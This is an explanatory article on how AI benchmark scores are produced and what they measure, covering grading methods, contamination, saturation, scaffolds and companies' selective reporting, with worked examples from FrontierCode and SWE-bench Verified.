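# Benchmark records of frontier language models and what they measure

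## How a benchmark turns a model's answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of grading, for comparing AI models. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores with nearly every release. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a "bench mark" was a groove that gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights.

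The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), announced improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. The first benchmark in the table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, is a coding test called FrontierCode 2.0. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest score anyone has reported on it at a given date, so Fable 5.2's 49.1% was the state of the art on FrontierCode 2.0 on the release date.

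The date of a comparison matters because a new release can change the ranking. In the same table, Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research work. Eight days later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked the new model first on that test.

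But 49.1% of what? The easiest way to find out is to follow one task from start to finish.

### One task, from prompt to average

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. FrontierCode's items are jobs on open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A project's maintainers, who look after it, decide which changes to merge, or accept into the code. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write the items for the first version, at over 40 hours an item. It keeps the items private, but *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) included one as an example when the benchmark came out in June. The version in Anthropic's table, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), builds on the same method with larger jobs and stricter criteria.

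In the example, a program prints warnings from many places in its code. The model has to write one function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and always sends it to the output channel for errors. Then it has to find every existing warning and make it use the new function.

The model receives all this as a prompt, the text it is given at the start. The prompt contains a short description of the job and the project's rules on testing, formatting and style. Cognition keeps its descriptions about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, because it wants to see whether a model can infer what a maintainer would want. Prompts vary between evaluators, even on simple tests. The research group Epoch AI looked at four software packages for running the same multiple-choice test and found that each used a different prompt.

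For a quiz question the model would now write its answer and be done. A coding job takes many steps, and for those the model needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. The model asks to see a file and the scaffold fetches it. The model edits the file and asks to compile the program, the scaffold returns the error messages, and the model tries again. At the end of the loop there is a patch, a set of changed lines of code. (Many writers call the scaffold a harness.)

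Whoever runs the test also picks a reasoning effort, a setting that fixes how much the model may think before it answers. Fable 5.2 scored its 49.1% at Xhigh, while the figure for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from a run at Medium, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. More thinking does not always raise the score. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable scored lower at Max, the top setting, than at Xhigh, and that its average cost per task was $44.70 at Max, compared with $6.72 at High.

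Next a grader marks the patch. FrontierCode's grader is a bundle of checks:

- It adds test files to the project and runs them, to see whether the new code does its job.
- It builds the program and runs the project's own style checks.
- It runs the tests that the model wrote against the old code, where they ought to fail. A test that passes before anyone has done the work tests nothing.
- It checks that the patch stays within limits on which files it may touch and how many lines it may change.
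- A second language model reads the patch and scores it against written criteria for code quality.

The maintainers marked some of these criteria as blockers, meaning they would reject a patch that failed any one of them. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero; otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model when the benchmark came out, kept failing the LOG_WARNING job. When a warning ran over several lines, the model sent the first line through the new function and printed the others the old way. A user would see exactly the same text, but one blocker requires the whole message to go through LOG_WARNING, because a programmer might later change where that function sends its output, and the lines of one message would then end up in different places. Lu and colleagues set out to measure whether a maintainer would merge the patch,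 and by that standard zero is the right mark, even though the program works and the job description does not mention messages of several lines.

The last step is averaging. For the first version, Cognition ran each model five times at every reasoning effort, averaged the five results at each effort, and published the best average. With 150 items, each average is based on 750 marks.

Most benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of items a model gets right, usually averaged over several runs. FrontierCode's headline score also reflects partial credit. Suppose a model attempts two tasks. One patch clears every blocker and earns 80% of the available weight, and the other fails a blocker and earns nothing. The pass rate is 50%, but the score is 40%. The score can never exceed the pass rate, because no patch can earn more than full marks. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, so it must have cleared every blocker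 in at least that share of its attempts, and probably in more.

The choice of items also changes the score a great deal. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 items, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, which Cognition released in October. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 47.6% and 28.6% on the same two versions, though neither model had got worse. A benchmark percentage is only meaningful when compared with another model's percentage on the same version of the same test.

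### Four ways to grade an answer

FrontierCode is unusual in mixing several kinds of grading. Most benchmarks rely on one of four.

The simplest scoring method is matching a multiple-choice letter. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. A typical prompt includes an instruction to finish with the word "Answer" and a letter, and a few lines of code extract the letter and compare it with the key. This takes little computation and leaves little room for dispute, but it depends on the model following the format. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong form. In its runs, three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, more because they formatted their answers badly than because they didn't know the science.

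Requiring an exact answer mostly removes the benefit of guessing. In the AIME, an American school mathematics contest also used to test language models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can compare the model's number with the right one. Where the answer may be a fraction or a formula, the program must also recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal. Only the final answer is marked, so a model that reaches the right number by a bad argument still gets the point.

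Software tests suit tasks with many acceptable solutions. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the grader runs a suite of tests on the code after the model has changed it and accepts any fix that passes. The accuracy of the score therefore depends on the tests. A wrong patch can pass if the tests cover too little, and a good patch can fail if they check for something the task never specified, such as the exact wording of an error message.

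Evaluators use a person or another model to judge qualities that none of these three methods can measure. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and a second language model reads each response, extracts the answer and decides whether it is correct. For AA-3D, a test of building interactive 3D scenes, Artificial Analysis uses human graders. Judges can assess more than a test suite can, but the result depends on who judges and what they have to decide. In Anthropic's table, two reasonable ways of grading AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, produce different winners. Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when the grader works through a list of written requirements, but Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead in head-to-head comparisons of the two models' work, with a rating of 1800 to 1785.

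### Public and private test sets

Every kind of grading depends on the model not having seen the items before. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text tends to include benchmarks that anyone can download. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can raise a score without any gain in skill, as a leaked exam paper can. OpenAI, which published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, wrote in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that the test had become "increasingly contaminated".

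Outsiders can read the items in a public test set, find mistakes and rerun the test to check a company's reported score. Keeping the set private protects the items from leaking, but everyone else must then trust the publisher about their quality. Cognition keeps FrontierCode private and offers to run the evaluation for any model developer. Epoch AI compromises between the two. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows models' full responses only on ten public questions. On its other tests, it makes visitors prove they are human before they can open the logs, so that automated programs gathering training text do not pick up the items.

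The privacy of a benchmark's questions is a matter of degree, because evaluators have to send a model the questions to test it. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the questions go to the company whose model is being scored. Epoch AI notes that developers' own services often have weaker data-security guarantees than outside hosts, which may discourage evaluators from using those services for private tests.

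### Why the tests keep changing

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The standard example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to chemistry, whose scores every developer quoted for several years. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, puts its saturation point at about 88% for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Beyond that, a gap of a point or two may come from chance or from mistakes in the answer key, so evaluators moved on to GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields.

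Scores on the replacement benchmarks are also rising toward the maximum. Fable 5.2 gets 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, according to The Next Web (2026). A better model could raise that score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### What people conclude from a record

People read three things into a record, and each goes further beyond the number than the one before.

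The most modest conclusion from a higher score is that the model is better at the test, meaning it would score higher again if both models were rerun under equal conditions. This conclusion can be wrong if the original settings differed, if the gap was due to chance, or if the test items were faulty or had leaked.

A bolder reading is that the model is more capable in general. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one index, and its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model's score of 65 points, the highest of 74 models, under the heading "Intelligence". Whether that label is justified depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Eriksson and colleagues define a benchmark as test data and a metric "conceptualised as representing" some task or ability. Someone has to judge that the test items represent coding or reasoning,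 and that judgment may be wrong. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on older coding tests often wrote patches that human maintainers would not accept.

The third conclusion is that a more capable model is more dangerous, and scores feed into official decisions about this risk. Eriksson and colleagues explain that benchmarks help to determine which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI writes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that accurate measurement matters for its safety and deployment decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. But a case in Anthropic's table shows that danger is hard to judge from a score alone. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted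 users, scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards around it.

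## Which models lead in reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding

No model leads in all four areas. As of early December 2026, either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on most tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon is one point ahead of the Claude models on one index of coding agents. The ranking depends on the test, and several well-known tests are narrower than their names suggest.

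### Reasoning: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The model has to work out each game's rules and goal by making moves and seeing what changes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses a game with six levels as its example. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026 as the third in a series that the researcher François Chollet devised.

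The foundation tested the games on people, who can solve all of them. It also compares how many moves a model and a person need, because it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The main difference was the scaffold. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the scaffold. This somewhat overstates the scaffold's role, since 62.7% was itself a record. ARC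 Prize also found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It also needed the provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With that adapter, the test can no longer show whether a newer model is better.

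ARC Prize also runs competitions, whose scores are easy to confuse with these. On 4 December it announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won on the older ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The winning systems are open source and run offline, unlike commercial models such as Astra. A December headline about a record on "ARC-AGI" could therefore refer to 91.25%, 72.56% or 100%.

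### Knowledge: GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions whose answers specialists know and other people can't easily find on the web. Its creators intended it for research on scalable oversight, the problem of checking an AI system's work when the checker knows less than the system. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) gives the subject mix as 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. The test has no history or law questions, and a model that got every biology question wrong could still score about 90%.

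Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects, but not evenly. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, biology and medicine 11%, and the humanities and social sciences together 9%. A model could therefore set a record by improving only at mathematics. In November, Anthropic published a score of 74.2% with tools for Fable 5.2. On HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge that Artificial Analysis runs, Fable 5.2 ranks first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

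Both tests use questions meant to be impossible to answer with a quick search, on the theory that such questions require reasoning. Baack and colleagues object that this confuses scarce information with difficult thinking. The middle name of a village's first postmaster, for example, may be very hard to look up, but knowing it takes no reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam states that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

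A test that gives no points for either a wrong answer or a blank rewards guessing. Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it gets right, but at max effort it guesses 59% of the time when it lacks the answer. Someone who relies on a model for facts might reasonably prefer one that gets slightly fewer questions right but guesses less often.

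### Mathematics: FrontierMath

In 2025, developers most often showed results on the AIME, a school mathematics contest. FrontierMath, whose problems were written by expert mathematicians, is far harder. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. These estimates are the closest thing the test has to a human baseline.

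Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. This version has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 problems are at research level.

A model working on a FrontierMath problem can write out its reasoning and run Python code. It has a limit of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and must submit once it has used 660,000. It submits a small program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. As on the AIME, only the answer is graded, and it scores one point if correct and zero otherwise.

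When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and declared the tier saturated. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, a launch-day report by 李 (2026) for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, gives the more exact figure of 97.6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that two of the tier's 43 problems are public, which leaves 41 private ones. Solving 40 of those 41 gives 97.6%, so if OpenAI ran the private set once, Astra missed one problem and a rival could beat its record only by solving all 41.

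OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, as Epoch AI discloses beside the benchmark. This access does not show that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, and Astra's score may well be legitimate. But other developers don't have the same access, so comparisons between OpenAI's models and theirs are fairest on problems OpenAI has never had.

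Tier 4 is nearly exhausted, so unsolved problems are now the harder test of mathematical ability. Epoch AI keeps a separate set of these, FrontierMath: Open Problems. They have no answer key to leak and no human solution to copy. AI systems have also solved open problems outside any benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These results show more about the top end of a model's ability than another point on Tier 4 would, but they are hard to turn into a ranking because the models solved different problems.

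### Coding: FrontierCode, FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench

Fable 5.2 leads two software engineering tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2. For FrontierSWE v2, Franzen reports scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The scores for both tests come from Anthropic's launch table of 9 November, which predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete a job using a computer's command line. OpenAI featured two of its versions, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, in its September launch. On the science version, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

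Programmers mostly use these models through a coding tool, a scaffold that often comes from the model's own developer. Artificial Analysis tests the model and tool together in its Coding Agent Index. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 18 November 2026) reports a score of 59 for Neon in Google's Antigravity and 58 for both Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Artificial Analysis treats these scores as level. Neon costs $6.86 a task, compared with $12.61 for Opus and $15.47 for Fable. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than the model it replaced. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its own predecessor, mainly because it more often left out key facts when answering questions about code.

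The table below gives the main scores. The ARC-AGI-3 score on the standard scaffold is from September and belongs to the older Astra.

| Area | Test | Model and setting | Score | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | November | Faisal |
| Reasoning | ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | GPT-6 Astra, max | 62.7% | September | ARC Prize |
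| Knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% | November | Anthropic |
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | September | 李 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2, Xhigh | 49.1% | November | Franzen |
| Coding | FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | November | Franzen |
| Coding | Coding Agent Index | Gemini 4 Neon, Xhigh, in Antigravity | 59 points | November | Artificial Analysis |

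### Split leadership

Fable 5.2 leads by a small margin when scores are averaged over many tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it has 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 62, Gemini 4 Neon with 61, Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Opus 5.5 with 59. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the same two models are also the top two on Epoch AI's overall index.

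The ranking behind the average varies by subject. Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra in factual knowledge and on CritPt, a test of reasoning in physics. Astra leads on scientific research tasks and on building 3D scenes, where its rating is 1318 to Fable's 1271. Earlier models also split the lead. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's mathematics index with 170, while Claude Fable 5.1 led its software index by 167 to 164.

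Two tests of the same skill can have different leaders. On an early version of a robotics test from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 79 and Fable 5.2 scores 75. Anthropic reported that Fable beat the other frontier models that ran on the same scaffold in RoboDojo, where a model steers a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Anthropic published that result before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But which company seems ahead in robotics depends on which result a reader sees.

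In the newest broad comparison, again, no model leads in everything. The research firm SemiAnalysis released the GDPx benchmark in November, with 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They chose 11 fields where they expect the best models to be worth most, including chip design, quantitative trading and law, and deliberately left out government and real estate. The overall ranking partly reflects this choice, and a different reasonable list of fields might have put another model first.

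### How companies choose the tests they show

A company that launches a model chooses which tests to include in the announcement, so it can make the model look better without changing any scores. If three models that were equally good overall took a hundred tests, each would come first on about 33 of them through luck and small differences in strengths. Each company could then publish a table of 15 tests on which its own model came first.

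In Anthropic's launch table for the Claude 5.2 models, one or the other of the two new models leads on 13 of the 15 lines, by Franzen's count. On the other two, Gemini 4 Carbon leads a business automation test by 53.9% to 51.4%, and Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 leads the head-to-head line for AA-Briefcase. The 13 wins combine those of Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, which leads the results in cybersecurity and protein design. The comparison with OpenAI's model on CyScenarioBench, one of the cybersecurity tests, is loose because the companies used different tasks.

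Several lines also have no score for Carbon, possibly because Google had released it only to a limited group when Anthropic published the table. Filling in the missing scores could reduce the Claude models' 13 wins but not increase them.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later and reported results on a partly different set of tests. Newsroom America mentions Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work with many steps, as well as Terminal-Bench-Science, the Vals Science Index and a set of legal assignments. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. It also noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks in which a fallback model was used, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, where Fable had just set the record, the reported comparison is between two OpenAI models. Sol came within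 half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost, which can help customers choose between those models but not between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Baack and colleagues looked for such habits across the industry. They recorded every benchmark in the main announcements of 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They left out technical documents because they wanted to know what companies tell the public. At least one benchmark appeared in 112 of the releases, and 231 different benchmarks appeared in total.

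Of the 231 tests, 146 (63.2%) cannot be used to compare companies because only one company reported them, and 89 of those appeared in just one release. The most widely reported test, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the fifteenth most widely reported, another mathematics contest, appeared in 16.0%.

To rank the tests by popularity, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers that showed a test by the number of releases that showed it, and took the square root. This stops one prolific developer from deciding the ranking. A test that one developer shows in 36 releases scores 6, while a test nine developers show in 16 releases scores 12. AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond and the coding test LiveCodeBench. SWE-bench Verified was seventh and Humanity's Last Exam ninth.

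Companies also disagreed about what the same test measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that included it labeled it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes labeled it reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". "Reasoning" scores in two announcements may therefore come from different kinds of test, such as programming problems in one and science questions in the other.

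The mix of benchmark authors is changing too. Across all benchmarks in the study, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks released in 2025 that Western developers featured, the industry share was 64.5%. OpenAI alone featured ten benchmarks it had made. Known faults don't seem to deter companies from featuring a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published a review disputing many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and more than 60% of that test's appearances in the study came afterwards.

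Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Their counts support a good part of this, though some of the variation arises because the sample includes models that produce images, audio or video, which wouldn't be expected to take the same tests as language models. Benchmark choices also vary less among closed models, such as the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose underlying files are not released. Among those, 23.7% of the benchmarks appeared in only one release, compared with 39.3% among models with downloadable files. The study covers only 2025, and its figures on skills involve more judgment than the simple counts, because one author sorted the benchmarks by skill before the others reviewed the result. Even with these qualifications, launch tables are a poor way to compare companies, since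 nearly a quarter of the benchmarks for closed models had no second release to compare with.

### What "tops the benchmarks" can mean

No model on sale in December 2026 leads in all of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding, but narrower claims can be true. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 at Xhigh effort scored higher on FrontierCode 2.0 than Gemini 4 Carbon at Medium effort and GPT-6 Astra. Later releases can't make this claim false, because it specifies the test version, the date, the known settings and the models compared. But it doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is the best model for coding. Nine days later, Gemini 4 Neon matched or slightly beat it on the Coding Agent Index, at less than half the cost per task.

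A claim that a model leads overall is a claim about its score on a particular index. Fable 5.2 at max effort leads Artificial Analysis's index. It is also the most expensive of the 73 models whose cost the firm lists, at $26.54 a task. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 3 points lower and costs about $4 a task.

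## How a SWE-bench Verified score is obtained

The 500 items in SWE-bench Verified are past bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. For about a year and a half after its release in August 2024, developers routinely reported a score on it when they launched a frontier model. The items, the grading software and the reviewers' labels are public, so anyone can trace how a score is produced, from a bug report to the final percentage.

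### From bug report to verdict

The item django__django-11451 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A Django site can offer several ways to log in, and the standard one compares a username and password with the site's database. Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported that this check wasted work when someone was logging in another way. It received no username but searched the database anyway, and since every account has a username, the search could never succeed. Django then ran its password hasher, an expensive calculation. (It does this for any unknown username, to make it harder for an outsider to tell from the response time which accounts exist.)

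Augustin suggested adding two lines that end the check immediately if the username or password is missing. The suggestion became pull request 11451, a proposed change to Django's code, which the project's maintainers merged.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned pull requests like this one into test items for language models. The changes to test files in each request became the hidden tests, and the rest became the gold patch, the code change human developers made to fix the bug. The gold patch for the Django item is the two lines from Augustin's report.

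The SWE-bench team then ran the tests on the old code and again with the gold patch applied. A fail-to-pass test fails the first time and passes the second, so it shows whether a change fixes the bug. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, so it shows whether a change breaks something that used to work. The median item in the original set has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

Testing a model on an item takes six steps:

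1. The evaluator restores the project to its state just before the fix, inside a container, a sealed-off environment with the right versions of Python and other software.
2. The model receives the text of the issue (the bug report or request) and the project's code. It does not receive the hidden tests or the gold patch.
3. The model reads, runs and edits the code through a scaffold.
4. The scaffold collects the model's edits into a patch.
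5. The grading software takes a clean copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests and the model's patch, and runs the tests.
6. The model gets the point if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. Otherwise it gets nothing, and a test that is missing from the results counts as a failure.

In the Django item, a model might search the project for the login function, open the file and add a check for missing credentials. A fail-to-pass test for this bug has to attempt a login without credentials and count the database queries. The old code makes one query, and a correct fix makes none. The grader never compares the model's patch with the gold patch, so a fix that looks different can still pass.

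A patch nearly identical to the gold patch can fail. Some Django sites identify people by something other than a username, such as an email address. On those sites the function starts with an empty username and fills it in from the other field. The gold patch puts its two lines after that step. A model that put the same two lines before it would fix the reported bug but lock those sites' users out. A pass-to-pass test that logs in with an email address would then fail, and the model would score zero on the item.

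Maintainers would still reject many of the patches that pass, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found.

### How the 500 items were chosen

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which left 11,407. Then they ran the code and dropped every candidate that failed to install or had no fail-to-pass test. The remaining 2,294 items make up the original SWE-bench.

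This process is almost entirely automatic, and some of the items it produced were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether this was a mistake. To pass, a model's patch has to display a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion that the model never sees.

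OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench items. Three developers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped an item if even one reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. It admits that this probably removed some good items, but it preferred that to keeping bad ones.

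The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other problems eliminated 68.3% of the items, leaving about 540. From these, OpenAI kept as many as it could that would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, then filled the rest of the benchmark at random from the others.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 16% of the original set with its best scaffold and 33.2% of the new one. Removing the impossible items must have contributed to this rise, because OpenAI found that scores also rose within each band of difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest. Fewer than 10% of the new set's items would take over an hour, compared with about 22% of the original set's, which could also raise the overall score but can't by itself explain the rise within bands.

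The selection also determined what kind of programming the test covers. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) says the test consists mostly of small, clearly described bug fixes in well-known projects. Gold patches change five lines on average for tasks rated at under 15 minutes, and 14 lines for tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

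Django supplies 231 of the 500 items, according to a count by the software developer Simon Willison, and the web framework Flask supplies one. A model that fixed every Django bug and half of the others would score 73%.

Many issues also contain a suggested fix, as Augustin's did. Critics call this "solution leak" and argue that it makes the test unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because real bug reports often include suggestions and many projects ask for them. Such items are realistic, but a model that solves the Django item has shown only that it can find the right file and put two suggested lines in the right place, not that it can work out a fix itself.

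### The scaffold

The scaffold can change a score as much as the choice of model does. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

Early results show how the scaffold affects a model's score. In 2023, models received no tools. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch from those files in a single response. At one common setting, the search found none of the files that needed editing in almost half the cases. Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the original items this way, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 items, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI.

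Later scaffolds let the model explore the code for itself, but they differ in the tools they offer and how the model must call them. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools in their scaffold correctly, which ended the attempt. Developers also train their models to work with particular scaffolds, and a skill learned on one does not always carry over to another.

Evaluators handle the scaffold in two ways. Some run every model on the same simple scaffold. The official SWE-bench leaderboard has a section for this, which uses mini-SWE-agent, a program that gives the model only a command line, though the full leaderboard accepts any system. Other evaluators use a company's own coding product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

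Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) includes both kinds of results from the same testing firm. The table shows them alongside some older comparisons from Brand and Denain.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 points | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, run by DeepSeek) | 24.6 points | Brand and Denain |
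| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% (without custom scaffold) | 70.2% (custom scaffold) | 7.9 points | Brand and Denain |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% (Codex) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 6.2 points | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8% (Claude Code) | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 2.8 points | Vals AI |

In the last two rows, both models surprisingly did worse in their own company's product than with a bare command line. The products were much faster and cheaper, though. GPT-5.5 took under two minutes and cost $0.65 per item in Codex, compared with about seven minutes and $1.36 in mini-SWE-agent. The companies may have set up their products to stop sooner, since customers care about time and cost as well as success.

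A shared scaffold is better for comparing models because everything except the model stays the same, although it favours models that are fluent with command-line tools. A product score is more useful to someone choosing a product to buy, but it combines the model's contribution with that of the software around it. Epoch AI recommends using the leading products to find out the most that current systems can do. The Vals AI results suggest that a simple scaffold is also worth trying, at least on this test.

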